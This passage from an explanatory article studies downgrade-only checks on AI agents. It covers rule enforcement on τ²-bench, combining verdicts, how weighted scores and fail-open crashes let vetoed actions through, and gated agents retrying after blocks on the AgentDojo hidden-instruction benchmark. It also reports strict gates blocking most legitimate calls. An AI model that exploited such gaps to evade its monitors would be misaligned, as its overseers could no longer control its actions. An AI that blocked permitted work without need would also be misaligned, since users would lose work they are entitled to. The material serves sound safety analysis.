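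On the τ²-bench policies, which the benchmark's developers wrote, the finished rules reduced violations from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent of the agent's changes to airline records, and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent in retail. Yu and colleagues counted violations with separate rules they wrote by hand, so this result is less circular than a count of zero from the enforcing code itself. Over half of the remaining retail violations were of two clauses that the language model had never turned into rules. The airline improvement is smaller if one reads the policy as letting a customer's single "yes" cover a whole batch of announced changes, because the violation rate without the rules is then 36.8 per cent.

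### Auditing the rules one at a time

Reddy and colleagues wrote their rules by hand for the same airline tasks. Each rule reads the proposed tool call and the booking database, then either allows the call or blocks it and gives a reason. (If a rule crashes, the call goes ahead, a choice discussed in the next section.) With four rules, the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. A second set of runs, three times as large, showed almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers ran that test only once and call the result suggestive.

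They then compared every blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. A block was correct if the reference solution also avoided that change.

| Rule | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a booking only if it is eligible | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Change baggage only as the allowance permits | 42 | 2 | 5% |
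| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Together, the four rules were right 80 per cent of the time, but the baggage rule was nearly always wrong. The audit also covered a fifth rule, on basic economy bookings, that the researchers left out of the final set. When they removed the five rules one at a time, only the loss of the cancellation rule reduced the agent's success. The passenger rule made no mistakes, yet the agent did no worse without it. That isn't necessarily a reason to delete it, because a rule may prevent a rare but serious error that 50 test tasks barely cover.

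These gains depend on the tools being permissive. The airline's cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even when the policy forbids it, and a wrong cancellation makes the task fail. Blocking it gives the agent another chance. The retail tools already reject most forbidden changes, and success there fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent with a similar set of rules, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers attribute most of the drop to a programming error that blocked corrected second attempts.

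Hong et al., Reddy et al. and Yu et al. all report that enforcement did not reduce success on the τ²-bench airline tasks. All three used versions of the same 50 tasks, so their results are weaker support than three independent findings would be. Reddy et al. also tested their rules on tasks they had seen while developing the rules, and they recommend a trial with fixed rules on new tasks.

### What no condition can capture

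Many AI agents write programs and run them. No algorithm can check these programs and block every dangerous one without also blocking some safe ones. The preprint *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) derives this limit from Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. The theorem states that, for any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

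A program that carries out a long calculation and then wipes a disk is dangerous only if the calculation ends. A check that always judged such programs correctly would have to determine which calculations end, and computer scientists have long known that no algorithm can do that in general. Limiting the program's memory and running time makes the question answerable in principle, but Franco and Gershenson show that the computation needed can still be impractically large.

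A check can get around the theorem by accepting errors of one kind. For example, it can block every program except those on a short list that someone has examined, though it will then stop many harmless programs. The theorem also has little bearing on the payment desk, where a proposal consists of an amount, an account and a few other fields, and comparing an amount with a limit always gives an answer. This is a good reason to give an agent a tool that pays invoices instead of a command line that can run anything. It may also explain why, in Hong and colleagues' review, all five benchmarks with verifiable rules for a whole agent concerned agents with a narrow job.

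Rule languages have a similar limit. A designer would like software to report any rule that can never fire, since such a rule gives false comfort. Ray shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a rule can fire if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, because two such counters can imitate any computer program. An algorithm can always tell in a more restricted language, where each recipient has a separate counter, counters only go up, and rules compare them with fixed numbers. That language can still express spending caps and the withdrawal of access. Software can therefore determine whether a rule such as "hold any payment that takes today's total for this account above 20,000" can ever fire.

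Yu and colleagues restrict their rules further, to a fixed list of 34 conditions for the three τ²-bench policies. This makes each rule quick to verify, but their program checks only one rule at a time. Two rules can pass separately and still block each other permanently if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

### When a rule outgrows its scope

A condition that is right for the cases its designer had in mind may be wrong for others. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes a system that records human approvals and verifies them before an irreversible action. The paper tests the system on historical records, including 236,532 machine translations that people had reviewed before publication on Wikipedia. In one simulation, a rule skipped human review if a passage was short, came from a low-risk subject area and passed tests of its terminology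 and structure.

The rule skipped an extra 8.2 per cent of reviews, or about 19,400 passages. It published these passages unchanged, but the human reviewer had decided otherwise for roughly 63 per cent of them. Reviewers corrected problems such as clumsy phrasing and bad word order, which the rule's tests could not detect. An edit doesn't prove that the original was wrong, but Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that the rule applied to cases for which it was not safe.

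This rule removed a safeguard, so its scope error would have published thousands of passages that a person would have changed. A downgrade-only rule with the same error would have sent up to 19,400 passages for unnecessary review. Enough extra reviews could delay the necessary ones, but they would not publish anything by themselves.

Bindschaedler and colleagues require every rule that skips a review to include a declaration of which cases it covers, what its tests verify, which failures they can't detect and how to undo its effects. The same declaration would suit a rule that restricts. If the desk's limit carried the note "supplier invoices only", anyone extending it to salaries would at least have to delete the note. Their system also records which version of the policy applied to each decision, so an auditor can tell a bad decision from one that was correct under a rule that has since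 changed.

### Why restrictions pile up

Conditions go out of date, and some systems now adjust them automatically. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a system that proposes changes to its own safety rules. A separate program, which the system cannot alter, determines whether each change tightens or loosens the rules and tests it on recorded cases. It rejects any change whose effect differs from what the proposal predicted. A change that passes can take effect immediately if it tightens the rules, but any change that loosens them must wait for a person to review it. In a demonstration, the system responded to some near misses by lowering its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. All the results come from Soni's own tests.

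Progent, described earlier, makes a similar distinction between narrowing and widening permissions. This distinction protects against a faulty or compromised program, which can make the rules stricter but cannot remove a safeguard. Soni observes that an unattended system can therefore only become more cautious. Whether that makes it safer depends on how the outcomes are ordered, as the ambulance example showed.

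It also means restrictions accumulate. The desk usually holds 300 payments a day, and its clerks can clear 400. Suppose that each month a program finds a near miss and lowers the limit slightly, which raises the number of holds by 4 per cent (another invented figure). Each change looks reasonable, but by the eighth month there are 410 holds a day and the backlog starts to grow.

People are unlikely to correct this without prompting. A manager who raises the limit may be blamed for the next fraud, while hardly anyone is blamed for a late invoice. Evidence for loosening is also scarce, particularly after a block. If the desk blocks a type of payment outright, it may never learn how many of those payments were legitimate. Clerks investigate held payments, so a hold produces that evidence. Automatic tightening should therefore usually lead to holds, and a person should decide whether to turn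 them into blocks.

The simplest remedy is to let each automatic restriction lapse after, say, 90 days unless someone renews it. But a lapse loosens a restriction, and if it happens unattended, it undermines the rule that only people may loosen them. The desk can reconcile expiry with that rule by having a person approve the expiry policy in advance and applying it only to restrictions that a program added. Limits that people set would stay until people changed them. A fraudster who learned the schedule could still wait for a restriction to lapse.

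If letting a restriction lapse would be too dangerous, a scheduled review is better. The restriction stays in force until a fixed date, when a named person has to keep, change or remove it. That person needs to know why the restriction exists, how often it fired, and how many of the held payments the clerks released. Soni's system already records the evidence behind each change and who or what approved it. Replaying recent payments without the restriction would show which ones the other checks would have stopped. If those checks would have stopped nearly all the frauds, the restriction probably does more harm than good.

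## Combining checks so that none can loosen another

A payment desk usually runs several checks on the same payment, and they often disagree. Suppose the desk's limit check holds a payment of 8,400, its account check passes it, and a language model that reads the purpose line returns a block. If restriction really is the safer mistake, the desk should take the most restrictive verdict. Write *o* for the outcome before the checks run and *v₁* to *vₙ* for their verdicts. Then

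final outcome = max(*o*, *v₁*, *v₂*, …, *vₙ*),

where max picks the outcome nearest the restrictive end of the outcome order. In this case the desk blocks the payment.

Besanson proves three consequences, all of which come from the way a maximum works:

- The order of the checks doesn't matter, because max(hold, block) equals max(block, hold).
- Running a check twice changes nothing, because max(hold, hold) is still hold.
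- Adding a check never permits more, because adding a member to a set can't lower its maximum.

He also ran 17,151 tests on the code that combines verdicts in his own system, covering every sequence of up to four verdicts, and found no exception.

Different teams can therefore add checks without studying each other's code. A badly written check may stop legitimate payments, but it can't release a payment that another check has stopped. False positives still add up as teams add more checks.

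Taking the strictest verdict doesn't stop a fraud that every check misses. Besanson simulated an agent that reorders stock under three controls, on its authority, its budget and the quality of its data. In one run, 329 decisions relied on values that were wrong but plausible. None of the controls tested for such values, and none caught any.

### Where order still matters

The proof treats each verdict as fixed, whatever the other checks do. Pipelines can break this assumption, for example by stopping at the first objection to save time. Reddy and colleagues run their airline rules this way. This is harmless in their case because a rule can only allow or reject a call, so the first rejection is also the strictest verdict. With three outcomes, a pipeline might stop at a hold when a later check would have blocked. A clerk would then see only "amount above 5,000", confirm the order by phone and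 release money to an account on the blocked list. The desk should stop early only after a block. Running every check also gives the clerk all the reasons at once. The program by Handschuh and colleagues records which sources set the outcome.

When a check depends on which earlier actions went through, adding another check can indirectly release an action that would otherwise have been held. Suppose (with invented figures) that the desk holds any payment that takes an account's total for the day above 20,000. If a payment of 15,000 goes out in the morning, the desk holds one of 8,000 in the afternoon. But if a new check blocks the morning payment, the afternoon payment goes out, because the day's total is only 8,000.

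This doesn't contradict the proof, which compares outcomes for one action in one given state. Besanson restricts his results to single actions and leaves sequences of actions open. A related mistake is to have the limit check add a payment to the total whenever it runs, because running it twice then counts the payment twice. The desk can easily avoid this by updating the total only when a payment goes out.

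### How a weighted score loses a veto

Many systems combine checks by adding up their scores, which can override an objection, as the earlier example of three averaged scores showed. Unequal weights make this problem harder to see. Suppose the desk weights its account check at 0.5, its limit check at 0.3 and its language model at 0.2. Each check scores 1 for no objection and 0 for a veto, and the desk releases any payment with a weighted total of at least 0.6.

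| Check that vetoes | Weight | Score if the other two raise no objection | Result at a pass mark of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | 0.5 | 0.5 | stopped |
| Limit check | 0.3 | 0.7 | released |
| Language model | 0.2 | 0.8 | released |

Only the account check has a real veto. To give all three one, the desk must set the pass mark above 0.8.

In general, let *W* be the sum of the weights, *w* the smallest weight and *τ* the pass mark. Besanson proves that the score can release a vetoed action exactly when

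*τ* ≤ *W* − *w*.

A vetoed action gets its highest possible score, *W* − *w*, when the check with the smallest weight objects and every other check gives full marks. Vetoed actions are therefore always kept from passing if and only if the pass mark is higher than *W* − *w*.

The condition covers only vetoes that score exactly 0. Besanson's system scores a block as 0 but a request for human review (a hold) as 0.25, so the other checks can override a hold more easily than a block. With the desk's weights and a pass mark of 0.85, every block stands. But if the language model returns a hold and the other two checks pass, the payment scores 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 and goes out. By the same reasoning as before, a hold that scores *h* is safe only if *τ* is greater than *W* − (1 − *h*)*w*.

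Besanson tried 66 sets of weights, each with four pass marks, for combining three checks that could each return one of five verdicts. Of the 125 possible combinations of verdicts, 98 contained at least one hold or block. The worst choice of weights and pass mark released the action in 48 of those 98 cases, while taking the strictest verdict released it in none.

Adding a check to a weighted score can make the score easier to pass. At a pass mark of 0.9, any one of the desk's three checks can block a payment. If the desk adds a fourth check with a weight of 0.2 and leaves the pass mark alone, a payment that the language model vetoes can score 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0 and go out. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 only delays the problem, because with ten equally weighted checks, a payment with a single veto can score 0.9 and pass.

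Scores can still be used to choose among options that every check already permits, as Besanson recommends. A desk could also use them to decide which held payments a clerk should look at first. Some designers give up single vetoes, for example by requiring two of three detectors to agree, and a later section covers when that makes sense.

### When a check rewrites the action

Taking the strictest verdict works only if all the verdicts concern the same action. In Besanson's example from the opening section, one control replaces a corrupt unit cost, which changes the value of an order that another control has already compared with a spending cap. In one simulated case, the order was worth 31.06 at the corrupt cost and 40.02 at the corrected cost, and the cap was 35.54. A pipeline that checks the original order but executes the corrected one exceeds the cap even though every check has passed.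 If the corrupt cost is too high, the cap can instead block an order that is actually affordable.

To show the effect, Besanson placed caps between the original and corrected values. In one run of 10,164 decisions, judging each order only once let 239 exceed their caps. These figures don't indicate how often the problem occurs in real companies, since he built the scenario to produce it.

Besanson's remedy is to make the corrections first, recalculate every figure that depends on them, and then run every check on the order that will be executed. With this procedure, no executed order broke any control in any of 30 runs. He also proves that the procedure is sound under seven assumptions. Most are requirements a designer can meet, for example that each check gives the same verdict for the same inputs and that the rewriting ends after a limited number of steps.

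The hardest assumption to meet is that nothing relevant changes between the final check and execution. Two payments of 12,000 to the same account could each pass a check against a daily limit of 20,000 if the desk checks them at the same time. To prevent this, the desk can reserve the amount during the final check and release it if the payment doesn't go out.

#### Two rewrites in different orders

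A second rewriting control creates another problem. When an order exceeds the budget, Besanson's budget control reduces the quantity to the largest amount that fits, rather than blocking the order. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent orders 100 parts at a recorded cost of 10 each, but the true cost is 20 each and the budget is 1,000.

| Order of the rewrites | After the first rewrite | After the second rewrite |
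|---|---|---|
| Correct the cost, then cut the quantity | 100 parts for 2,000 | 50 parts for 1,000 |
| Cut the quantity, then correct the cost | 100 parts for an apparent 1,000 | 100 parts for 2,000 |

In the second case, the budget control doesn't reduce the order because it seems to fit the budget. Running every check again at the end would catch the overspending, but it would leave the company with a held order instead of 50 parts. Re-running the checks keeps the result within the rules, but the result still depends on the sequence in which the checks run.

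Besanson applied both orders to 243 combinations of quantity, recorded cost, true cost, money budget and carbon budget. The results differed in 86 of them, and in 150 of 200 further combinations outside that grid. These differences show that order can matter, but both shares depend on the values he chose to test, so they are weak evidence of how often it does in practice. He concludes that the order of rewrites belongs in the written policy, where people can review it and track changes to it.

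Rewrites can also undo each other. If one control cuts an order to 50 parts to fit the budget and another rounds it up to 80 because the supplier sells boxes of 40, the two could keep changing the order forever. Besanson does not solve the general problem of three or more rewriting controls. A simple safeguard is to let each control rewrite the order once, then hold the order if it still fails any check.

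#### Rewrites that only narrow

Some rewrites combine as simply as verdicts do. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the software company Redpanda, describes a gateway between AI agents and their tools. The gateway can cap how many records a query returns, filter the records and limit which fields the agent sees. If several rules set a cap, the lowest applies. If several rules list permitted fields, the agent sees only the fields on every list. The order of the rules doesn't affect either result, for the same reason that order doesn't affect a maximum.

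Checks that only narrow an action can still have side effects. A narrower query may change which records appear on the first page, so the agent may see records it otherwise wouldn't have, though only ones it was entitled to see. Removing a field from an update is safe only if the receiving system then leaves the stored value unchanged. If it doesn't, Millstone and colleagues say the gateway must refuse the update. Rules that mask parts of a text have no natural order of strictness, so the gateway applies them in a fixed sequence.

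#### Where the replacement comes from

A control that rewrites values needs a source for the replacement, and that source can be wrong. Besanson's control replaced a bad value with the most recent one that had passed its data-quality test. Sometimes a wrong but plausible value passed the test, and the control later used it as a replacement. In simulated daily ordering, this happened an average of 14.7 times per run. When the control could reuse a value only after three consistent readings in a row, the average fell to 0.2.

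Millstone and colleagues require a person's approval to apply only to the exact request that the gateway held, including every detail that a rule might depend on. For example, a clerk who releases a payment of 8,400 has not approved a later version with a different amount or account. Their design also doesn't let an approver reverse a denial by the data's owner. Their public prototype can hold a request but not resume it, so their experiments don't test how well this works.

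### When a check gives no verdict

Taking the strictest verdict requires a value for every check, including any that timed out. Handschuh and colleagues describe two options for a system that combines rules with a language model. If the model doesn't answer, a strict union counts that as a hold, while the rule floor described earlier uses only the rules' verdict.

| Verdict of the rules | Verdict of the model | Strict union | Rule floor |
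|---|---|---|---|
| release | hold | hold | hold |
| release | no answer | hold | release |
| hold | no answer | hold | hold |
| block | no answer | block | block |

Both designs are downgrade-only, so the choice between them must depend on costs. For an accidental day-long outage, the rule floor was much cheaper at the payment desk. The calculation changes when the model fails on only a few payments, because the content of those payments may have caused the failures.

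Suppose (with invented figures) that the model gives no usable answer for 50 payments a day, that each fraud costs 5,000, and that holding a payment costs 15. If the failures are random and 1 in 1,000 of the payments that pass the rules is fraudulent, letting all 50 through costs 50 × 0.001 × 5,000 = 250 on average and holding them costs 50 × 15 = 750, so the rule floor is cheaper. But if a fraudster discovers that a very long purpose line makes the model reply in the wrong format, and sends five more payments that way, letting them all through costs about 25,000, while holding all 55 costs 825.

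Combining the two designs therefore seems sensible. The desk could use the rule floor when the model's service is down for every payment, and hold a payment when the model is working but can't give a usable answer about it. The desk would need to tell these failures apart, which the design by Handschuh and colleagues makes possible by recording a failed call, a reply in the wrong format and an answer of "unclear" as separate results. If a fraudster can bring down the whole service, that is still a reason to prefer the strict union.

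Rules can also return no verdict. In the sample program by Handschuh and colleagues, the rules compare the amount with a limit, so they return no verdict on a payment with no amount unless the account is on the blocked list. If the model then returns "release", there is no verdict from the rules to override it. Handschuh and colleagues advise adding a cautious default to the rules wherever the data may be incomplete.

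Reddy and colleagues made the opposite choice for their airline rules. If a rule crashes, the program logs the error and lets the agent's call go ahead, so that a programming mistake doesn't block legitimate calls. This is reasonable in their experiment, because a crash only returns the agent to how it worked before the rules were added, and no one in the benchmark is trying to crash them. A payment desk can't assume that no one will try, because a fraudster might find that a malformed date in an invoice disables the check. Any design that fails open should raise an alarm when crashes become frequent, since a rule that always crashes stops nothing and can go unnoticed.

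A proof that no check can loosen another may not cover checks that crash or hang. The preprint *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a pipeline for AI agents in which each deciding stage can set the outcome to "block" and no stage can set it back. The design guarantees this when the stages run one after another. The preprint leaves crashes and hangs for future work and reports no experiments.

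#### Corrections before the verdicts meet

A verdict can also change before it is combined with others. In one system that Handschuh and colleagues examined, a function edited the language model's answer before it reached the rules. Sometimes the function turned a "yes" into a "no", which only made the result stricter. But it could also turn "unclear" into "yes" if the text matched a certain pattern. The rules then combined the edited answers correctly, and only a note in the explanation text showed the change.

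If such a correction can only restrict, it should be combined as a separate verdict alongside the original answer. Taking the strictest verdict then prevents the correction from loosening anything, and the record shows which of the two decided the outcome.

### The rule in access control

Access-control systems have long used the same rule to decide who may read a file or call a service. XACML, a standard language for writing access policies, offers it as "deny-overrides", where one applicable denial overrides any number of permissions. In Amazon Web Services, an explicit deny in any policy that applies to a request overrides every allow. Cedar, the policy language that Millstone and colleagues use, denies a request if any applicable rule forbids it.

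Amazon Web Services and Cedar refuse any request that a rule denies, and also any request that no rule permits. They therefore combine deny rules, which are downgrade-only checks, with rules that can approve. Adding a permission may let through requests that the system used to refuse, which adding a denial cannot do, so an auditor should review new permissions more carefully than new denials.

The preprint *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies deny-overrides to AI agents. Its monitor records which earlier messages and documents may have influenced each action. One rule denies an email to an outside address if the email depends on sensitive data and untrusted text may have influenced it. If any rule denies an action, the monitor blocks it. Otherwise, the action runs if some rule allows it. If no rule denies or allows the action, the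 monitor follows a default, which the operator can set to allow or deny.

Rules in this system can build on other rules, so adding a rule can permit more actions. One of the examples denies a protected call unless the action has approval. Adding another denial can only restrict the agent further, but adding a rule that widens what counts as approval will let more calls through, even though that rule doesn't explicitly allow anything. A reviewer needs to trace the definitions behind each denial.

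#### Policies in tiers

The gateway by Millstone and colleagues uses the same idea to divide authority between people. The owner of the data writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do. An agent's builder can add a second policy, which can only narrow the owner's. If the owner lets agents read all engineering issues but not delete them, the builder can confine an agent to one project but cannot let it delete anything. The gateway denies, defers or permits each call according to the strictest result from the two policies.

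Millstone and colleagues prove that the second policy can never extend what the first allows, provided that the gateway sees every call and knows for certain which agent made it. An agent without a policy of its own gets everything the owner permits. If the gateway treated an unrecognised agent as one without a policy, an agent could gain access by hiding its identity. So the gateway refuses the call when it can't establish the agent's identity or load its policy. Any system that narrows a general permission needs a similar precaution, because losing the narrower policy widens access.

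A benchmark of 3,621 trials, using four language models and simulated versions of two business tools, mainly compared agents with and without the gateway. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. The failure rate was 57.6 per cent without the gateway and 0.2 per cent with it. The share of tasks fulfilled also fell, from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent. These results cover the whole gateway, including its removal of sensitive fields, so they don't show how much the two tiers contribute. Redpanda also developed the production system on which the prototype is based, and nobody independent appears to have repeated the test.

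### The invoice experiment

An experiment with invoices gives the most direct evidence of how much it helps to combine two different sources of verdicts and apply the strictest one. A team at the October 2026 hackathon built an agent that decides whether to pay invoices by combining Apertus v1.5, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, with checks written in ordinary code. The team tested it on 500 synthetic invoices, of which 300 must not be paid, and on a second set with 600 such invoices.

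| Result | Model alone | Code checks alone | Strict union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly paid, first set | 178 of 300 | 89 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Wrongly paid, blind set | 337 of 600 | 174 of 600 | 29 of 600 |
| Legitimate invoices held, first set | 2 of 200 | not given | 7 of 200 |

The strict union pays a bad invoice only if both the model and the code miss it. If they had missed invoices independently, they would both have missed about 53 in the first set (300 × 178/300 × 89/300) and about 98 in the blind set. In fact, they both missed none in the first set and 29 in the blind set. The model and the code therefore tended to miss different invoices, which is one of the conditions under which Handschuh and colleagues recommend the design.

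The drawback was that the share of legitimate invoices wrongly held rose from 1 to 3.5 per cent. At least five of the seven wrongly held invoices must have been stopped by the code checks or because the model gave no usable answer.

Zero errors in 300 invoices is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.3 per cent, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval. The error rate on the blind set, which the team ran before adding further checks, was 4.8 per cent. That is probably the better guide to how a new system performs on invoices its designers haven't seen.

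Synthetic invoices may also favour the code checks, because a programmer can write a check for each kind of fault in the test. Real fraudsters would look for faults that nobody had thought of. Handschuh and colleagues took all these figures from result files in the team's repository and did not rerun the experiment. Their own version of the payment program has only been tried on recorded answers.

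## Working out what harm the check rules out

A designer can make two kinds of promise about a downgrade-only check. The first, a relative bound, is that the pipeline does no more harm with the check than without it. The second, an absolute bound, is that harm stays below a stated maximum, for example that at most 500,000 a day can go to accounts the desk has never paid before. The relative bound holds even if the check is very inaccurate, but it depends on four assumptions that often fail. The absolute bound holds only if the check can test the limit exactly and every payment goes through the check.

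### The relative bound

Number the day's proposals from 1 to *n*. For proposal *i*, let *sᵢ* be the true situation, such as whether the payment is fraudulent, and let *oᵢ* and *oᵢ′* be the outcomes before and after the check. Write *h*(*o*, *s*) for the harm that outcome *o* does in situation *s*. By definition, *oᵢ′* is at least as restrictive as *oᵢ*. If a more restrictive outcome never does more harm, then *h*(*oᵢ′*, *sᵢ*) ≤ *h*(*oᵢ*, *sᵢ*) for every proposal, and adding these up gives

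Σ *h*(*oᵢ′*, *sᵢ*) ≤ Σ *h*(*oᵢ*, *sᵢ*).

The left side is the day's harm with the check, and the right side is the day's harm without it. The argument doesn't depend on the check's accuracy, so even a check that decides by coin toss satisfies the bound. But the bound doesn't measure how much harm the check prevents. If the check passes everything, the two sides are equal.

"Harm" here has to mean the harm that the check is there to prevent, which for the payment desk is money lost to fraud. If it also included clerks' time, the argument would fail at once, because holding a legitimate payment costs 15 and releasing it costs nothing. Suppose the desk tosses a coin for each of its 10,000 daily payments and holds half of them, and clerks recognise every held fraud. Fraud losses fall from 100,000 to about 50,000 a day, as the bound promises. The 5,000 holds cost 75,000, though, so the desk is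 25,000 a day worse off. (All figures for the desk in this section are invented.)

The derivation uses four assumptions:

- A more restrictive outcome is never the more harmful one.
- Blocking one action doesn't make another action worse, so the day's harm is a sum of separate terms.
- Proposals don't change in response to the check, so both sides add up the same cases.
- Nobody relaxes another safeguard because the check exists, so each *oᵢ* is the same on both sides.

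### How the assumptions fail

Holding back an ambulance, or blocking a property payment and forfeiting a deposit of 50,000, violates the assumption that restricting an action does no more harm than leaving it alone. A weaker bound still holds if the designer can ensure that restricting an action does at most *c* more harm than leaving it alone. The check then adds at most *c* times the number of actions it restricts. For example, if *c* is 50,000 and there are at most three property payments a day, the check can add at most 150,000 a day.

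Actions with several steps often break the assumption that blocking one action leaves the others unaffected. Suppose an AI agent is moving customer records to a new server by copying the files and then deleting the originals. A check blocks the copy because it is too large but allows the deletion because the agent has permission to delete those files. The agent then deletes the originals, losing records that would have been preserved without the check. The usual remedies are to evaluate the steps as one action, or to hold the remaining steps whenever the check blocks one of them.

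The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and large investment firms, describes a similar incident in May 2018 at Citigroup Global Markets, the American bank's London broker. A client wanted to transfer 3,516,027 shares of one company to Citigroup, so the firm had to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was above its limit of 20 million euros. If both had stayed blocked, the transfer would only have been late. But the monitoring system had not shown staff that the two orders belonged together, and they saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got an order for 2,000,000 shares into the closing auction, with no price limit and no matching sale. The purchase pushed the price up, the price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost 2.7 million dollars.

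People also relax other safeguards when a new check is introduced. Suppose the desk's clerks catch 12 of 20 daily frauds by phoning payers, and the other eight cause losses of 40,000. The desk then installs a check that stops half of all frauds, and the clerks stop phoning. Ten frauds now get through and losses rise to 50,000, even though the check performs as its designers expected.

In January 2021, Citigroup's equities business asked engineers to switch off some checks in the system that routes orders to exchanges, because another system upstream already performed them. According to the PRA, a software bug meant that the change also disabled other controls, including one against duplicate orders. In May 2021, the router began generating about 600 orders a second for one company's shares, and it created 1,066,493 before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed first, because the disabled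 control could not alert the firm. The request was sound for the checks that were duplicates, but anyone who removes a check because another one exists should test the pipeline afterwards.

### When a block changes the next proposal

A fraudster whose payment of 8,400 is on hold may instead send two payments of 4,200, both under the desk's limit. The desk then loses as much as it would have without the check. If the fraudster sends three, the desk loses more.

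Ray's preprint, discussed earlier, gives a small model of this kind of response. An agent makes a proposal, and a judge gives it a high or low risk score. Forty per cent of proposals score high, and 80 per cent of those are harmful. Of the 60 per cent that score low, 20 per cent are harmful. If the check allows the proposal, the episode ends; if it blocks it, the agent tries again with a proposal that scores low. When the blocked proposal scored high, 60 per cent of retries are harmful.

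Without a check, the chance of harm is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. A check that blocks every high score reduces it to 0.36, of which 0.12 comes from low-scoring proposals and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 comes from retries after a block. Leaving out the retries would overstate the check's benefit. If every retry were harmful, the chance of harm would be 0.12 + 0.4 = 0.52, which is higher than without the check.

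A check works better if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In the same model, Ray works out how many acceptable proposals a check must block, on average per episode, to keep the chance of harm at 5 per cent. The best rule that uses earlier scores blocks 0.55. A rule that uses only the current score and whether this is a retry blocks 0.86, and a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14. The numbers in the model are made up, but the results suggest that a desk should look harder at any payment that resembles one it has just stopped.

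#### Why old records can't predict the response

Ray also proves that if blocking may change later proposals, no analysis of runs without a check can reliably predict how well a check will work. The proof compares two systems in which the judge gives every proposal the same score. If the first proposal goes ahead, nothing harmful follows in either system. If a check blocks it, one system stops safely, while the other makes a new proposal that may be harmful. Without blocking, the two systems leave identical records, but a check that must prevent all harm has to block once in one system and twice in the other.

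Replaying old payments through a new rule, as recommended earlier, is still a good way to find false positives and programming errors. But it gives no information about what fraudsters will do once the rule is live, so the desk needs a trial to find that out.

#### The reruns

To measure such responses, Ray ran an AI agent on AgentDojo, the hidden-instruction benchmark described earlier, with and without a gate. The agent was a small language model with 7 billion parameters. Another language model scored each tool call for risk, and the gate dropped any call that scored at or above a threshold. Each condition had 949 episodes.

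| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| light | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| strict | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most of the attacks by blocking nearly four in five calls. The drawback was clearest in the 560 episodes with office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. There, the strict gate blocked 85 per cent of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The light gate's apparent benefit could be due to chance.

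Ray then reran the other 389 episodes and compared each one with and without the gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, and 5 succeeded only when it was present. With the light gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. According to Ray, a blocked call sends the agent down a different path, which sometimes leads to another attack.

Some of these differences may be noise. Without any gate, the same 389 combinations of task and attack produced 45 successes in the original run and 38 in the rerun, although Ray had set the models to vary as little as possible. Comparing two ungated runs episode by episode would show how many attacks succeed in one run and fail in the other by chance. The 5 cases under the strict gate are few enough that this variation could matter. It matters less to the practical conclusion that the light gate blocked one call in eight for little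 or no detectable protection.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed list of examples was a poor guide to these results. When Ray tested 23 judges on such a list, no other judge was clearly better than the 9-billion-parameter model he used as the reference. Yet as a gate, that model didn't significantly reduce successful attacks at any of the three thresholds he tried. On banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35 per cent of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 of 144, and task success fell from 41 to 33 per cent. A better threshold might have stopped more attacks, but the only way to find out is to run the agent with the gate in place.

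#### Responses that come before the block

People who know that a check exists may change their behaviour before it has blocked anything. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move ended trading for the day. The market fell far enough to trigger both halts on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when trading was over within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

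A trading halt is harmless to an investor who can wait, but an investor who needs to sell today has a reason to sell before it begins. As the index nears the level that triggers a halt, more investors have that reason, and their selling pushes the index closer to it. Economists call this the magnet effect, which Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described in a theoretical paper in 1994. In a later model by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile, so the market is more likely to reach the level that triggers it.

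Two days in January are weak evidence that this is what happened in China. The market had fallen steeply in the summer of 2015 without a circuit breaker, so it might have fallen on those days anyway. The two limits were also close together. Once trading resumed after a fall of 5 per cent, a further fall of about 2 points closed the market, so investors had to act quickly.

A daily payment limit can cause a smaller version of the same rush. If the limit resets at midnight and staff know that it is usually reached by noon, they will send their payments early and with less care. Fraudsters will do the same. Keeping the exact limit secret reduces the rush but makes it harder for honest users to plan.

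### Absolute bounds from caps

The relative bound gives little assurance if the pipeline could do enormous harm without the check. To give an absolute bound, the check must enforce a hard limit on some quantity that restricts how much harm the pipeline can do.

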